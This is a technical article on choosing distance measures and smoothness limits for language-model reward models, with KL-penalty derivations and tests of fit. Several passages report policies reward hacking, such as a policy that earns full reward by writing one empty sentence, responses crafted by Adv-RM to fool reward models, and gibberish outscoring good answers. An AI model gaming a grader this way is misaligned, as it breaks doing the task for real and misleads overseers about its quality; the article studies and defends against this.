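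For a reward model, though, underestimating distance is harmful, because the two texts in a contrast pair must be able to receive different scores. If a developer's distances are only ever too long, imposing both constraints is safe, since scores that track merit satisfy both. If they are only ever too short, it is better to use the larger distance. Word-edit and sentence-encoder distances err both ways, putting A too close to B and too far from C.

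No choice of weights can fix that error. C is farther from A than B is under both word edits (11 against 1) and the encoder (0.60 against 0.35), so it is also farther under every weighted sum and every weighted maximum of the two, and all of these merged distances fail the test of fit.

Some attacks on text classifiers limit both the number of changed tokens and the embedding distance of each swap. These attacks have the same difficulty, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses character edits instead.

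When two distances do make different mistakes, the right weights for combining them may depend on who wrote the texts. Frias's rule combining cosine with shared words failed on separately written texts for this reason. In the project's own texts, faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their words with the original. In the separately written texts, they shared 6% to 79%, so shared wording was no longer a good indicator of whether the meaning had survived.

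## When a policy can profit from the mismatch

A reward model's score may change sharply between texts that are close under a distance its constraint doesn't use, but this does no harm until a policy exploits it. To do so, the policy must be able to produce a text that scores higher without being better, and the gain must outweigh the KL penalty. A constraint under a poorly chosen distance can make this possible by letting small edits raise the score, by forcing good and bad answers to score almost the same, or by hardly limiting the score of a bad answer that is far from ordinary ones.

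### What a score advantage is worth

With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the reference model and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

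r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, the solution is

π(y) = c · π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

for some constant c. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered a result already known in control theory. Dividing the solution for a response y′ by the solution for a response y removes c:

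π(y′)/π(y) = π₀(y′)/π₀(y) · exp(Δr/β), where Δr = r(y′) − r(y)

A score advantage of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of y′ against y by exp(Δr/β).

| Score advantage Δr | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 485 million |

Suppose the reference model opens one reply in 1,000 with a certain phrase, and that the phrase adds 2 to any reply's score. At the optimum, about 5% of replies open with it if β is 0.5, and nearly all do if β is 0.1.

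The tolerance for tie pairs should therefore depend on β. A difference of 0.5 between two equally good responses has a modest effect at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by 148. To keep the factor below 2, the difference has to stay below 0.69β.

Under a Lipschitz condition, Δr is at most L · d, so the factor is at most exp(L · d/β). Only the ratio of L to β matters here. Halving every score halves L, but if the developer then halves β so that the policy learns as much as before, the resulting policy is exactly the same.

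A larger β also reduces the policy's shift towards real improvements, because the formula treats deserved and undeserved score advantages alike. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) observed this in a task where a policy could exploit its grader. Without regularisation, the policy did so in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

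Real training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses, because a network can learn to repeat one response more easily than to match the whole optimal distribution. Some developers now omit the KL penalty, which leaves nothing in the objective to offset even a small score advantage.

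A policy also has to discover a response before training can reinforce it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used rewards computed by a program, only two of eight language models learned to exploit a loophole unaided. After being trained on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which used the loophole, most models learned to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended up exploiting it more than 96% of the time. One 8-billion-parameter model still almost never exploited it. The initial rate of hacking is also a poor guide to the risk. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to become dominated by hacking than one that rarely hacks.

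### Small edits that raise the score

A policy can remove the word "likely" from an answer with a single edit, making the answer sound more confident and perhaps score higher, although it is less accurate. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight reward models on this change and twelve other faults, using 1,203 pairs of a good and a faulty response. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys prepared good answers, a language model rewrote each to introduce one fault, and law students checked the results. The faulty answers were almost exactly as long as the originals.

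On the 70 test pairs in which one answer had its hedges removed, the reward models preferred the properly hedged answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model scored 77%, and the two worst scored 40% and 21%. The models also did poorly when an answer left out one element of a legal test (62% on average). When an answer reversed which side has to prove its case, they preferred the correct version at least 87% of the time.

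These figures count preferences without measuring the size of the score differences, so they don't give a Lipschitz constant. But they show that a small edit can raise the score while lowering merit. If the confident version scores 1 higher and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4.

A limit on how much each word edit can change the score would reduce this gain. With L = 0.1, removing five hedges could add at most 0.5 to the score, but a reward model that learned to penalise the removal could also subtract at most 0.5. The constraint reduces the reward for a bad edit by bringing the two answers' scores closer together, but a tie would also be a problem.

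HARVE itself is a repair that leaves the text-to-vector part of the reward model alone and edits only the linear head u:

1. Find pairs in which the faulty answer outscores the good one.
2. For each kind of fault, average the difference between the two hidden states, which gives a direction.
3. Subtract from u its component along these directions, multiplied by a strength α.

With α = 1, the score no longer responds to differences along the directions, which amounts to using a pseudometric that ignores them. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model, and it was always above 1, so the edited head penalises what it used to reward. On the kinds of fault it targeted, the edit raised the share of correct preferences by 21 points on average, while the better of two fine-tuning methods raised it by about 7. They have not tested whether a policy trained against the edited reward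 model hacks less.

### Near-ties that make errors free

If a constraint keeps the scores of a true and a false answer close, the policy gains little reward by giving the true one. Suppose the reference model gives the false answer 70% of the time. If the true answer scores 2 points higher and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the true answer 96% of the time. But if the distance comes from an encoder that places a sentence and its negation close together, the constraint may limit the gap to 0.35, as in the earlier example about additional funding. The optimal policy then gives the true answer only 46% of the time. This can happen without the policy discovering any new exploit, because the reference model already produces the false answer.

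Near-ties also let other sources of reward determine which answer scores higher. If the false answer comes with a polished opening that adds 0.5 to its reward, it outscores the true one by 0.15.

Training can produce near-ties without any constraint, as it did in the two process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues studied. Rephrasing usually changed the models' scores by less than 0.1, but their response to faulty reasoning was uneven. Attaching a solution to the wrong question lowered the average score by only 0.32 in the Qwen model and 0.20 in the Skywork model. Removing the question lowered it by 0.07 in Qwen and 0.20 in Skywork.

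The researchers then trained a small language model on competition mathematics (AIME) with each process reward model as the only source of reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With a smaller version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step.

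This happens because Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, and a text with no mathematics has no step to mark down. An empty answer therefore ties with a perfect one and is far easier to write. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and was unlikely to solve such problems, so the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly a stronger policy would switch to empty answers.

In the Skywork run, the average score for solutions to new problems rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after it. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions, the average fell to 0.47, so 43% of the gain depended on the exact wording. Rephrasing had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, although those tests used a larger version of Skywork. A policy may therefore find texts whose scores depend heavily on wording, even if a sample of ordinary texts includes none. A paraphrase penalty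 trained on such a sample could miss them too.

### Texts too far away for the constraint to matter

A Lipschitz condition only loosely limits how much the reward can differ between two texts that are far apart. The table shows how large a difference it still allows for values of L from earlier examples.

| Distance | L | Largest distance | Largest score advantage | Largest factor on the odds, β = 0.5 |
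|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits, 200-word responses | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | about 10⁸⁷ |
| Sentence encoder | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | about 1,300 |
| Meaning (0 or 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 55 |

Under word edits, the limit on the score difference between a text and a complete rewrite of it is so high that it has no effect. Distances with a small maximum restrict every pair, including pairs that should score differently. The two-valued distance keeps all scores within 2 of one another, which rules out the earlier ranking, where the correct answer scored 2 above the vague one and the vague one 2 above the dangerous one. The encoder distance with L = 1.8 causes the near-tie described above.

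*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimisation will lead the policy, and not only on existing labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a system called Adv-RM that looks for such places. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The training reward is

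r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y), as long as r₁(y) exceeds the target's average score for ordinary responses

where r₁ is the target, r₂ the second reward model and λ a weight of about 10. Responses below the threshold always earn less than those above it. The method assumes that when the two reward models disagree this strongly, the response is probably bad.

The researchers compared it with methods that make small changes to existing responses. An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacking response above an ordinary one but the judge ranks them the other way. In the simulated test, the judge was a large reward model that had also supplied the target's training labels. In the other tests, people judged attacks on three leading reward models.

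| Method | Simulated test | Skywork 27B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | Nemotron 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping in synonyms | 19% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Ordinary policy, trained for too long | 8% | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Rewriting responses in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, never succeeded in the simulated test. Under a stricter standard, where the judge's score had to be about two standard deviations below average, synonym swaps never succeeded, while Adv-RM still always did. So a reward model can pass a test based on small changes and still give high scores to bad responses that the test doesn't cover.

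The faults differed between reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Removing punctuation takes many small edits, so not every success was far from an ordinary response. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that even top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good answers.

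The table also helps to judge the practical risk. Adv-RM shows that a language model can reach these texts when its training rewards it for finding them. The ordinary policy, trained only to raise the target's score, produced far fewer successes, even though it trained for three times as many steps as gave the best result. Bukharin and colleagues note that the ordinary policy's responses in the simulated test were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

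### Why a wrong region can be wide and smooth

Smoothness does not make an error small. The Lipschitz condition also limits how quickly the score can fall, since

r(y′) ≥ r(y) − L · d(y, y′)

If a bad response scores 5 and L is 0.1 per word edit, every text within ten edits of it scores at least 4. With L = 1, those scores could fall as low as −5. Lowering L therefore widens any region of bad responses that still score highly, which makes the region easier for a policy to find and harder to leave by accident.

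The height of the region depends on the nearest response y₀ that the reward model scores correctly:

r(y) ≤ r(y₀) + L · d(y, y₀)

A bad response can score 5 even under a smoothness limit of L = 0.1 points per word edit, if it is 50 edits from a response that deserves its score of 0. The score can rise by 0.1 with each edit, so a smoothness test would find no jump.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the width of such regions. They took eight flawed solutions, searched for 100 tokens that would raise the score when added to each of them, and recorded how much of the gain survived when they altered the tokens slightly. For the small Skywork model, the tokens raised the average score of these solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and that of eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large around these tokens as around random ones. The tokens were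 mostly formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". This suggests that the regions are wide because many tokens each add a little to the score, so changing one loses little of the gain.

The results for the two larger process reward models were weaker. The score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen's fell, although the volume around the tokens was again larger than around random tokens. The experiment therefore shows that wide wrong regions exist in one model, but not how common they are.

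Research on image generators supports the opposite view. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to sharp regions of the reward model and reduces it by flattening them. The generator is trained directly on the reward model's gradient, so narrow peaks between realistic images can mislead it. A language policy receives only the scores of texts it has written, so the result may not apply to it. The evidence also comes mainly from other automatic scores, supported by a small human study.

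### Retraining on discovered failures

A developer can add the failures it finds to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the responses that Adv-RM had found with better-than-average ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train against the final reward model for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

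In the simulated test, the policy's peak performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

Retraining mainly addresses distant texts, by adding correctly scored responses where there were none. The smoothness constraint then extends each correction to nearby texts. Suppose retraining lowers a failure's score to −5, and the constraint limits the change in score to L = 0.25 per word edit. Every text within eight edits of the failure can then score at most −3. Without such a limit, the policy might escape the correction by changing one word.

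Retraining can also make a reward model penalise harmful small edits, as far as L allows. It can't undo a near-tie forced by the constraint, because more examples can't widen the gap beyond the constraint's limit. Adv-RM also relies on the second reward model to detect the failure, so it misses errors that both models share.

### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

A developer can instead subtract points from responses unlike those the reward model knows. The Lipschitz condition itself suggests how. If a known response scores 3 and a new text is 20 word edits away, L = 0.5 allows the new text any score from −7 to 13. The extension formula given for embeddings assigns the highest score that all known responses allow. The cautious choice is the lowest, which is the largest value of

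r(y) − L · d(y, z)

over all known responses y, where z is the new text. If merit satisfies the same Lipschitz condition and the known scores are right, this score never exceeds the text's merit. But it would also give most good new responses very low scores.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity from data. They train a small network to predict one of the reward model's hidden states on typical responses, and use the score

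r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the actual hidden state, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction error tends to be small on familiar responses and larger on unusual ones. Accuracy at the prediction task isn't the goal, and larger networks that predicted better were slightly worse at preventing hacking, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

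They tested the method by having a language model write up to 512 answers to each question and selecting the highest-scoring one. The table shows the share of selected answers that were correct, first at the best number of answers per question and then at 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | With penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
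| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The small network had learned only from the first kind of question. On the other two kinds, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave the best results, so using the reward model made the results worse. Familiar answers were more likely to be in the required format, which may explain part of the gain.

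The penalty makes distant texts less attractive if the small network detects them as unusual. It does little about a false answer that differs from a true one by a "not", or about a missing hedge, because both read like ordinary responses. The experiment also only selected among answers from a fixed language model. A policy under training could learn to write responses that score well and keep the penalty low, and nobody has reported how well the method works in that case.

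Disagreement between reward models is another common measure of unfamiliarity. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with quality was −0.70 on responses that Adv-RM generated, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise while the policy still produces ordinary responses.

### Flatness in the policy's parameters

Gradient regularisation changes how the policy trains and leaves the reward model alone. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

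J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J(φ) is its average score and γ is a weight. The second term steers training towards settings where a small change in the parameters hardly changes the average score. To estimate its effect cheaply, they compute the gradient, move the parameters a small step along it, compute the gradient again, and use the difference.

They argue that at the flat maxima this favours, the policy rarely produces two close responses with very different scores. By the proof mentioned earlier, this removes one source of reward model error if merit is smooth. They assume that responses are points in a continuous space, which texts are not, so the case for language models rests on experiments.

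Gradient regularisation did best in those experiments. With a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions, a language model judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response in 44% of cases without regularisation, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularisation. In another test, a weak language model graded answers to school mathematics questions. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

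The method addresses narrow peaks, including small edits that earn large rewards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, although they had not seen one. The policy that learned to write a single empty sentence is close to an example. If every response to a prompt is the same sentence, every score equals the group's average and the gradient is zero. A developer who watched the gradient to detect hacking would see nothing wrong. They would also miss near-ties, because flatness doesn't indicate whether two answers should score differently.

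### Doubting fragile advantages

SignCert-PO, a related method, considers changes to the reward model's linear head u, unlike methods that seek flatness in the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much u would have to change to move a response's score to the other side of its group's average, which would reverse the policy's update.

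Let A be a response's score minus the group's average, h its hidden state, and h̄ the group's average hidden state. Then A = ⟨u, h − h̄⟩, and changing u by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage A by 1 − ε/radius before the update. With ε = 0.1 and ‖h − h̄‖ = 4, a response 1 point above the average has a radius of 0.25 and keeps 60% of its advantage. A response 0.2 points above the average has a radius of 0.05, so its advantage is multiplied by −1 and the update makes the response less likely.

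The radius is a score difference divided by a distance, the same ratio that a Lipschitz constant limits. SignCert-PO gives more weight to responses for which this ratio is high, so it does not penalise sharpness. For a response above the average, the adjusted advantage is A − ε · ‖h − h̄‖, where the second term penalises the response for being unlike the rest of the group. The method therefore offers some protection against distant texts, but less once the whole group has drifted towards them. It also stops small score differences that may be noise from influencing the policy. But when a forced near-tie leaves a true answer only slightly ahead of a false one, the method may discard that small lead too.

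On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summary higher than a human one in 60% of cases when the policy was trained with the method, compared with 21% after ordinary training. The gain was much smaller for most larger policies, and one 1.5-billion-parameter policy showed none. With a very weak KL penalty, the policy collapsed with or without the method, so the method supplements the penalty but can't replace it.

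### When the reward model changes during training

The odds formula assumes a fixed reward model, but in co-training an exploit raises the reward only until an update corrects it. The policies in *Countdown-Code* and the one trained against Qwen needed at most 100 steps to adopt an exploit, so a reward model that changes every few hundred steps would have been updated too late. Baldo and colleagues avoid waiting for a retrained reward model by having a separate language model look for emerging habits in the policy's responses during training and write a rule against each one. A judge applies the new rules from the next batch onwards. This works for habits that a language model can notice and describe, whether they involve small edits or distant texts.

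A policy can still produce an exploit after the reward model has been corrected. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a process reward model against a generator, proves that with a KL penalty the optimal generator gives every response a probability above zero, as long as the reference model does. Suppose an exploit starts at one response in 1,000, and an update lowers its score by 2 relative to other responses. With β = 0.5, the policy still produces it about 18 times in a million. The cycling described earlier can therefore start again if the reward model loses the correction.

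Smoothness helps here because it limits how much the policy can change from one version of the reward model to the next. The score advantage of one response over another can change at most from L · d to −L · d, so the optimal odds can change by at most a factor of exp(2L · d/β). For two responses four word edits apart, with β = 0.5, that factor is about 3,000 if L is 0.5 and about 5 if L is 0.1. The limit is useful only for fairly close responses, since L · d again becomes too large for distant ones.

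Updates also bring labelled examples closer to what the policy currently writes, so a new exploit is nearer to a correctly scored response. This doesn't help with a forced near-tie if the distance comes from a frozen encoder, because the true and false answers stay just as close together and must still get nearly equal scores. The policy can then keep giving the false answer however often the reward model trains on examples that mark it as wrong.

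## Testing a reward model under several distances and making the choice

A limit under one distance can leave large score changes under another, so a developer should test a reward model under every candidate distance, including those that played no part in its training. The test takes six steps:

1. Set aside tie pairs and contrast pairs that the reward model has never trained on. Some of the paraphrases should come from people, or from a different model than the one that wrote the training paraphrases.
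2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt, and compute the typical standard deviation of their scores, s.
3. For each pair and each candidate distance d, compute the ratio |r(y) − r(y′)| / (s · d(y, y′)).
4. For pairs at distance zero, where the ratio has no value, record |r(y) − r(y′)| / s.
5. Report the median and the 95th percentile, separately for tie pairs and contrast pairs.
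6. Search for worse pairs, and report the largest value found.

Dividing by s makes reward models comparable, because multiplying every score by 10 would otherwise multiply every ratio by 10. Viswanathan and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt separately. This suits a training method that divides by each group's spread, but it magnifies tiny differences when a prompt's responses are all about equally good.

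A high ratio is a fault in a tie pair but may be correct in a contrast pair. The developer should therefore also report how many contrast pairs reach the required gap in the right direction. Otherwise, a reward model that gives every text the same score would get the best result.

The upper end of the ratios matters more than the middle, because training will push a policy toward the exceptions. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports both a typical and a high figure for a related quantity, the change in a text's expected future value when the next-token probabilities shift slightly. The fitted slope was about 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5, nearly 40 times as high.

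### Searching for the worst case

The search should be extensive. Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses to make them outscore the preferred ones, trying 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. They warn that smaller searches make reward models look more robust than they are. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on several kinds of attack. The average number of steps counts each failed attack as 512 steps.

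| Edits | Ordinary: successful attacks | Average steps | Robustly trained: successful attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and words added, removed or swapped | 93% | 98 | 63% | 276 |
| Plausible word replacements | 99% | 49 | 97% | 83 |

On plausible word replacements, the success rates were almost equal, but the robustly trained model withstood many more edits, so the developer should report the number of edits as well as the success rate. Someone should also read the worst pairs, because a search can find an edit that really improves the response.

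The largest ratio found is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a constant valid around one text may fail elsewhere. Adv-RM, which trains a language model to find failures, is a useful addition because it can find texts far from any ordinary response.

### Pairs at distance zero

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) offers a useful measure for paraphrases, the score crossing rate. The paper tests reward models that score a robot's progress towards a goal, and it rewords the goal while keeping the robot's actions the same. The score crossing rate is the share of cases in which one wording gets a failure-level score and another gets a success-level score. It doesn't depend on which wording counts as the original.

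A text reward model has no fixed score that counts as success, but the policy's average score can serve as the threshold. If one paraphrase scores above the average and another below it, the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely, although they are equally good. The number of paraphrases per response should stay the same across tests, because having more paraphrases makes it more likely that some will score above the average and others below it.

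### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose s is 2, so the tolerance of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the required gap of 2 becomes 1. The developer has limited the ratio under the norm on token embeddings to 0.4. As before, each word is one token, and each changed row differs by 1.

| Answer | Score | Change from A, divided by s | Embedding distance from A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
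| A, the original | 4.0 | | | |
| B, the negation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| C, the paraphrase | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| D, the misspelling | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| E, the added compliment | 4.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The reward model passes under the embedding distance because no pair of these five answers, in the table or not, has a ratio above 0.4. It fails under the paraphrase distance. A and C are at distance zero, so their scores should differ by at most 0.25, but they differ by 1.2, and the true answer C scores below the false answer B. The median change over the three tie pairs with A is 0.1, so reporting only the median would hide the failure.

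The limit would have to be about 0.08 to keep A and C within the tolerance, but A could then outscore B by only 0.2, not the required 1. The developer should add paraphrases to the training data instead of lowering the limit.

### Setting L

The test of fit gives a range for L. If the range is empty, as it is for most of the distances above, it makes sense to prioritize the contrast pairs, because extra training examples can't widen a reward gap beyond what the constraint allows.

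L also limits how much scores can vary across the policy's responses. Let the policy write two responses to the same prompt independently, with scores r and r′. Both scores have the same distribution, so

E[(r − r′)²] = E[r²] − 2E[r]E[r′] + E[r′²] = 2(E[r²] − E[r]²) = 2 Var(r)

By the Lipschitz condition, (r − r′)² is at most L²d², where d is the distance between the two responses. Taking the average and dividing by 2 gives

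Var(r) ≤ ½ · L² · E[d²]

If the root-mean-square distance between responses is 0.4 under a sentence encoder, the standard deviation of their scores is at most 0.28L. With L = 1.8, that is about 0.5. If the responses differ enough in merit that their scores should have a standard deviation of 1.5, L must be at least 5.3. Under word edits, with a root-mean-square distance of 150 edits and L = 0.5, the bound is 53, which is too high to have any practical effect.

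For the two-valued distance based on meaning, E[d²] is the probability that two responses differ in meaning. If that happens 10% of the time and L = 2, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.45. A bound this low is acceptable because most of the responses should score the same. But under any distance, a policy's responses often become more alike during training, which tightens the bound even though L stays the same.

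Within the permitted range, the developer can train reward models at several values of L and compare them. Loss on held-out preferences is not enough to choose between them. Tamber and colleagues' robustness training, at its strongest setting, raised this loss above that of the ordinary reward model. But a language model judge preferred the policy trained with the robust reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 42.5%, with the rest tied. A medium setting with a lower loss did about equally well.

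### Low variance slows learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy learns slowly when its responses all get similar scores, however accurate the ranking. The time needed to raise the average merit by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

Var(r)^(−1/3)

where Var(r) is the average variance over the training prompts at the start. If a tenfold cut in L reduces the variance a hundredfold, this minimum time rises by a factor of 4.6.

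The researchers tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model to stand in for true merit. They made one of the tested reward models by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It raised merit more slowly than the other models, which had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. In the first few passes through the data, one of these less accurate models did better than the true scores. In longer runs, progress with the inaccurate models stopped sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

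Many training methods divide by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels any uniform squeezing of the scores. Whether this helps depends on how much of the remaining difference is noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division can speed up learning by giving larger steps on prompts where the objective is smoother. But *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both quality and variety when training on noisy scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model.

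A badly chosen distance can create the second situation. Suppose differences in merit give the scores a standard deviation of 1 and noise adds a standard deviation of 0.3, so noise makes up 8% of the variance. If the constraint pushes the scores of true and false answers together and cuts the standard deviation due to merit to 0.2 while the noise stays the same, noise makes up 69% of the variance, and the division then magnifies mostly noise.

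A KL penalty adds to the difficulty. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts for multi-step agents by reward variance. The rewards' contribution to the update grew with the variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a similar term for randomness stayed about the same. Those two terms therefore dominated the update on low-variance prompts, and the agents drifted towards reasoning that ignored the question. Training only on the higher-variance prompts in each round improved the results.

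### Useful and harmful variance

Viswanathan and colleagues object that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Differences between good and bad responses help a policy, while differences between equally good ones mislead it. The two parts add up to the total:

Var(r) = variance of the average scores of the merit levels + average variance within a level

For the question about Wimbledon winners, Skywork V1's scores for five correct and two wrong names have a variance of 63. About 60% of this comes from differences between equally good answers. A developer who measured only the total variance would conclude that this reward model gives the policy plenty to learn from.

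Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some errors in the score are harmless and others even help. A bad response that scores below the policy's average usually doesn't become more likely, even if its score is wrong. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true rewards settled on it and barely improved for a long time. When the researchers lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best response.

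This result is evidence against strong smoothing. Giving a near miss almost the same score as the right answer held the policy back, and a Lipschitz constraint tends to produce such close scores.

Shang and colleagues also designed a measure of accuracy that ignores errors below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would give the best policy. But its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, so a test on fixed pairs can rule out a bad reward model but can't replace a training run.

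### The choice for three uses

| | Code and mathematics | Short factual answers | Long open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 if a checker finds two solutions equivalent, otherwise 1 | 0 if two answers are equally right for the question, otherwise 1 | 0 if people judge two replies equally good, otherwise 1, with a loose limit per word edit |
| Tie pairs to add | Renamed variables, reordered steps | Full sentence and bare answer, different right answers | Same content in another style |
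| Contrast pairs to add | One changed operator or number, a solution to another problem, an empty answer | One changed name or number, an added "not" | Same style with a warning or a hedge removed |
| Main cost | Running tests or proofs for every pair | Full lists of accepted answers | Human judgement, repeated as the policy changes |
| Sign of failure | The score rises but unseen tests don't pass more often | The policy settles on one right answer, or wrong answers score close to right ones | One opening or theme spreads while an outside measure falls |

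A test can show that two programs are not equivalent by finding a valid input on which their results differ, but programs that pass the same tests may still differ on other inputs. Shang and colleagues note that unit tests are always incomplete, and that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer. A developer should therefore test the pairs on inputs that the policy's training never uses.

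The checker can also supply part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using programs for every criterion they can decide and a model only for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes StitchCUDA, a system for code. It combines a model's judgment with the result of running the program, so code that looks good but doesn't work earns nothing.

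Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two formal constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit of half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. A large difference in reward between a nearly right program and a right one can therefore be useful, and L should be high enough to allow it.

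For short factual answers, edit distance and sentence encoders are poor choices, so a list of accepted answers is safer where one exists. The list has to include every right answer, or the reward model will learn to mark the missing ones as wrong.

Long replies are the hardest case because no program can check them and people often disagree about which is better. For these replies, the limit on how much the reward can change per word edit is only a safeguard, and it should be at least as large as the required reward gap.

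### Repeating the test during co-training

In co-training, test results soon go out of date. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. After each round, the developer should therefore build new pairs from the latest policy's responses and recompute s, E[d²] and the ratios. The developer should also keep the old pairs in the test, because a fault that an earlier update corrected can return.

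The model that judges equivalence has to be separate from the reward model. Otherwise, the reward model could count any two responses with similar scores as equivalent and would always pass the test. The judge should also stay fixed during co-training, so that a change in the results reflects a change in the reward model. People should check a sample of its judgments in each round, since the policy may begin to write in ways that the judge handles badly.

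The last step is a short policy training run with an independent measure of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses two judges to grade the same responses at regular checkpoints. One judge supplies the reward, and the other, which is stronger, is not used in training. A widening gap between their scores indicates reward hacking. Hacking tends to start late, so a run that ends too early can miss it. A single measurement at the end can't show when the stronger judge's scores began to fall. The run should continue until the independent measure has clearly peaked, or for as long as the real training will last.

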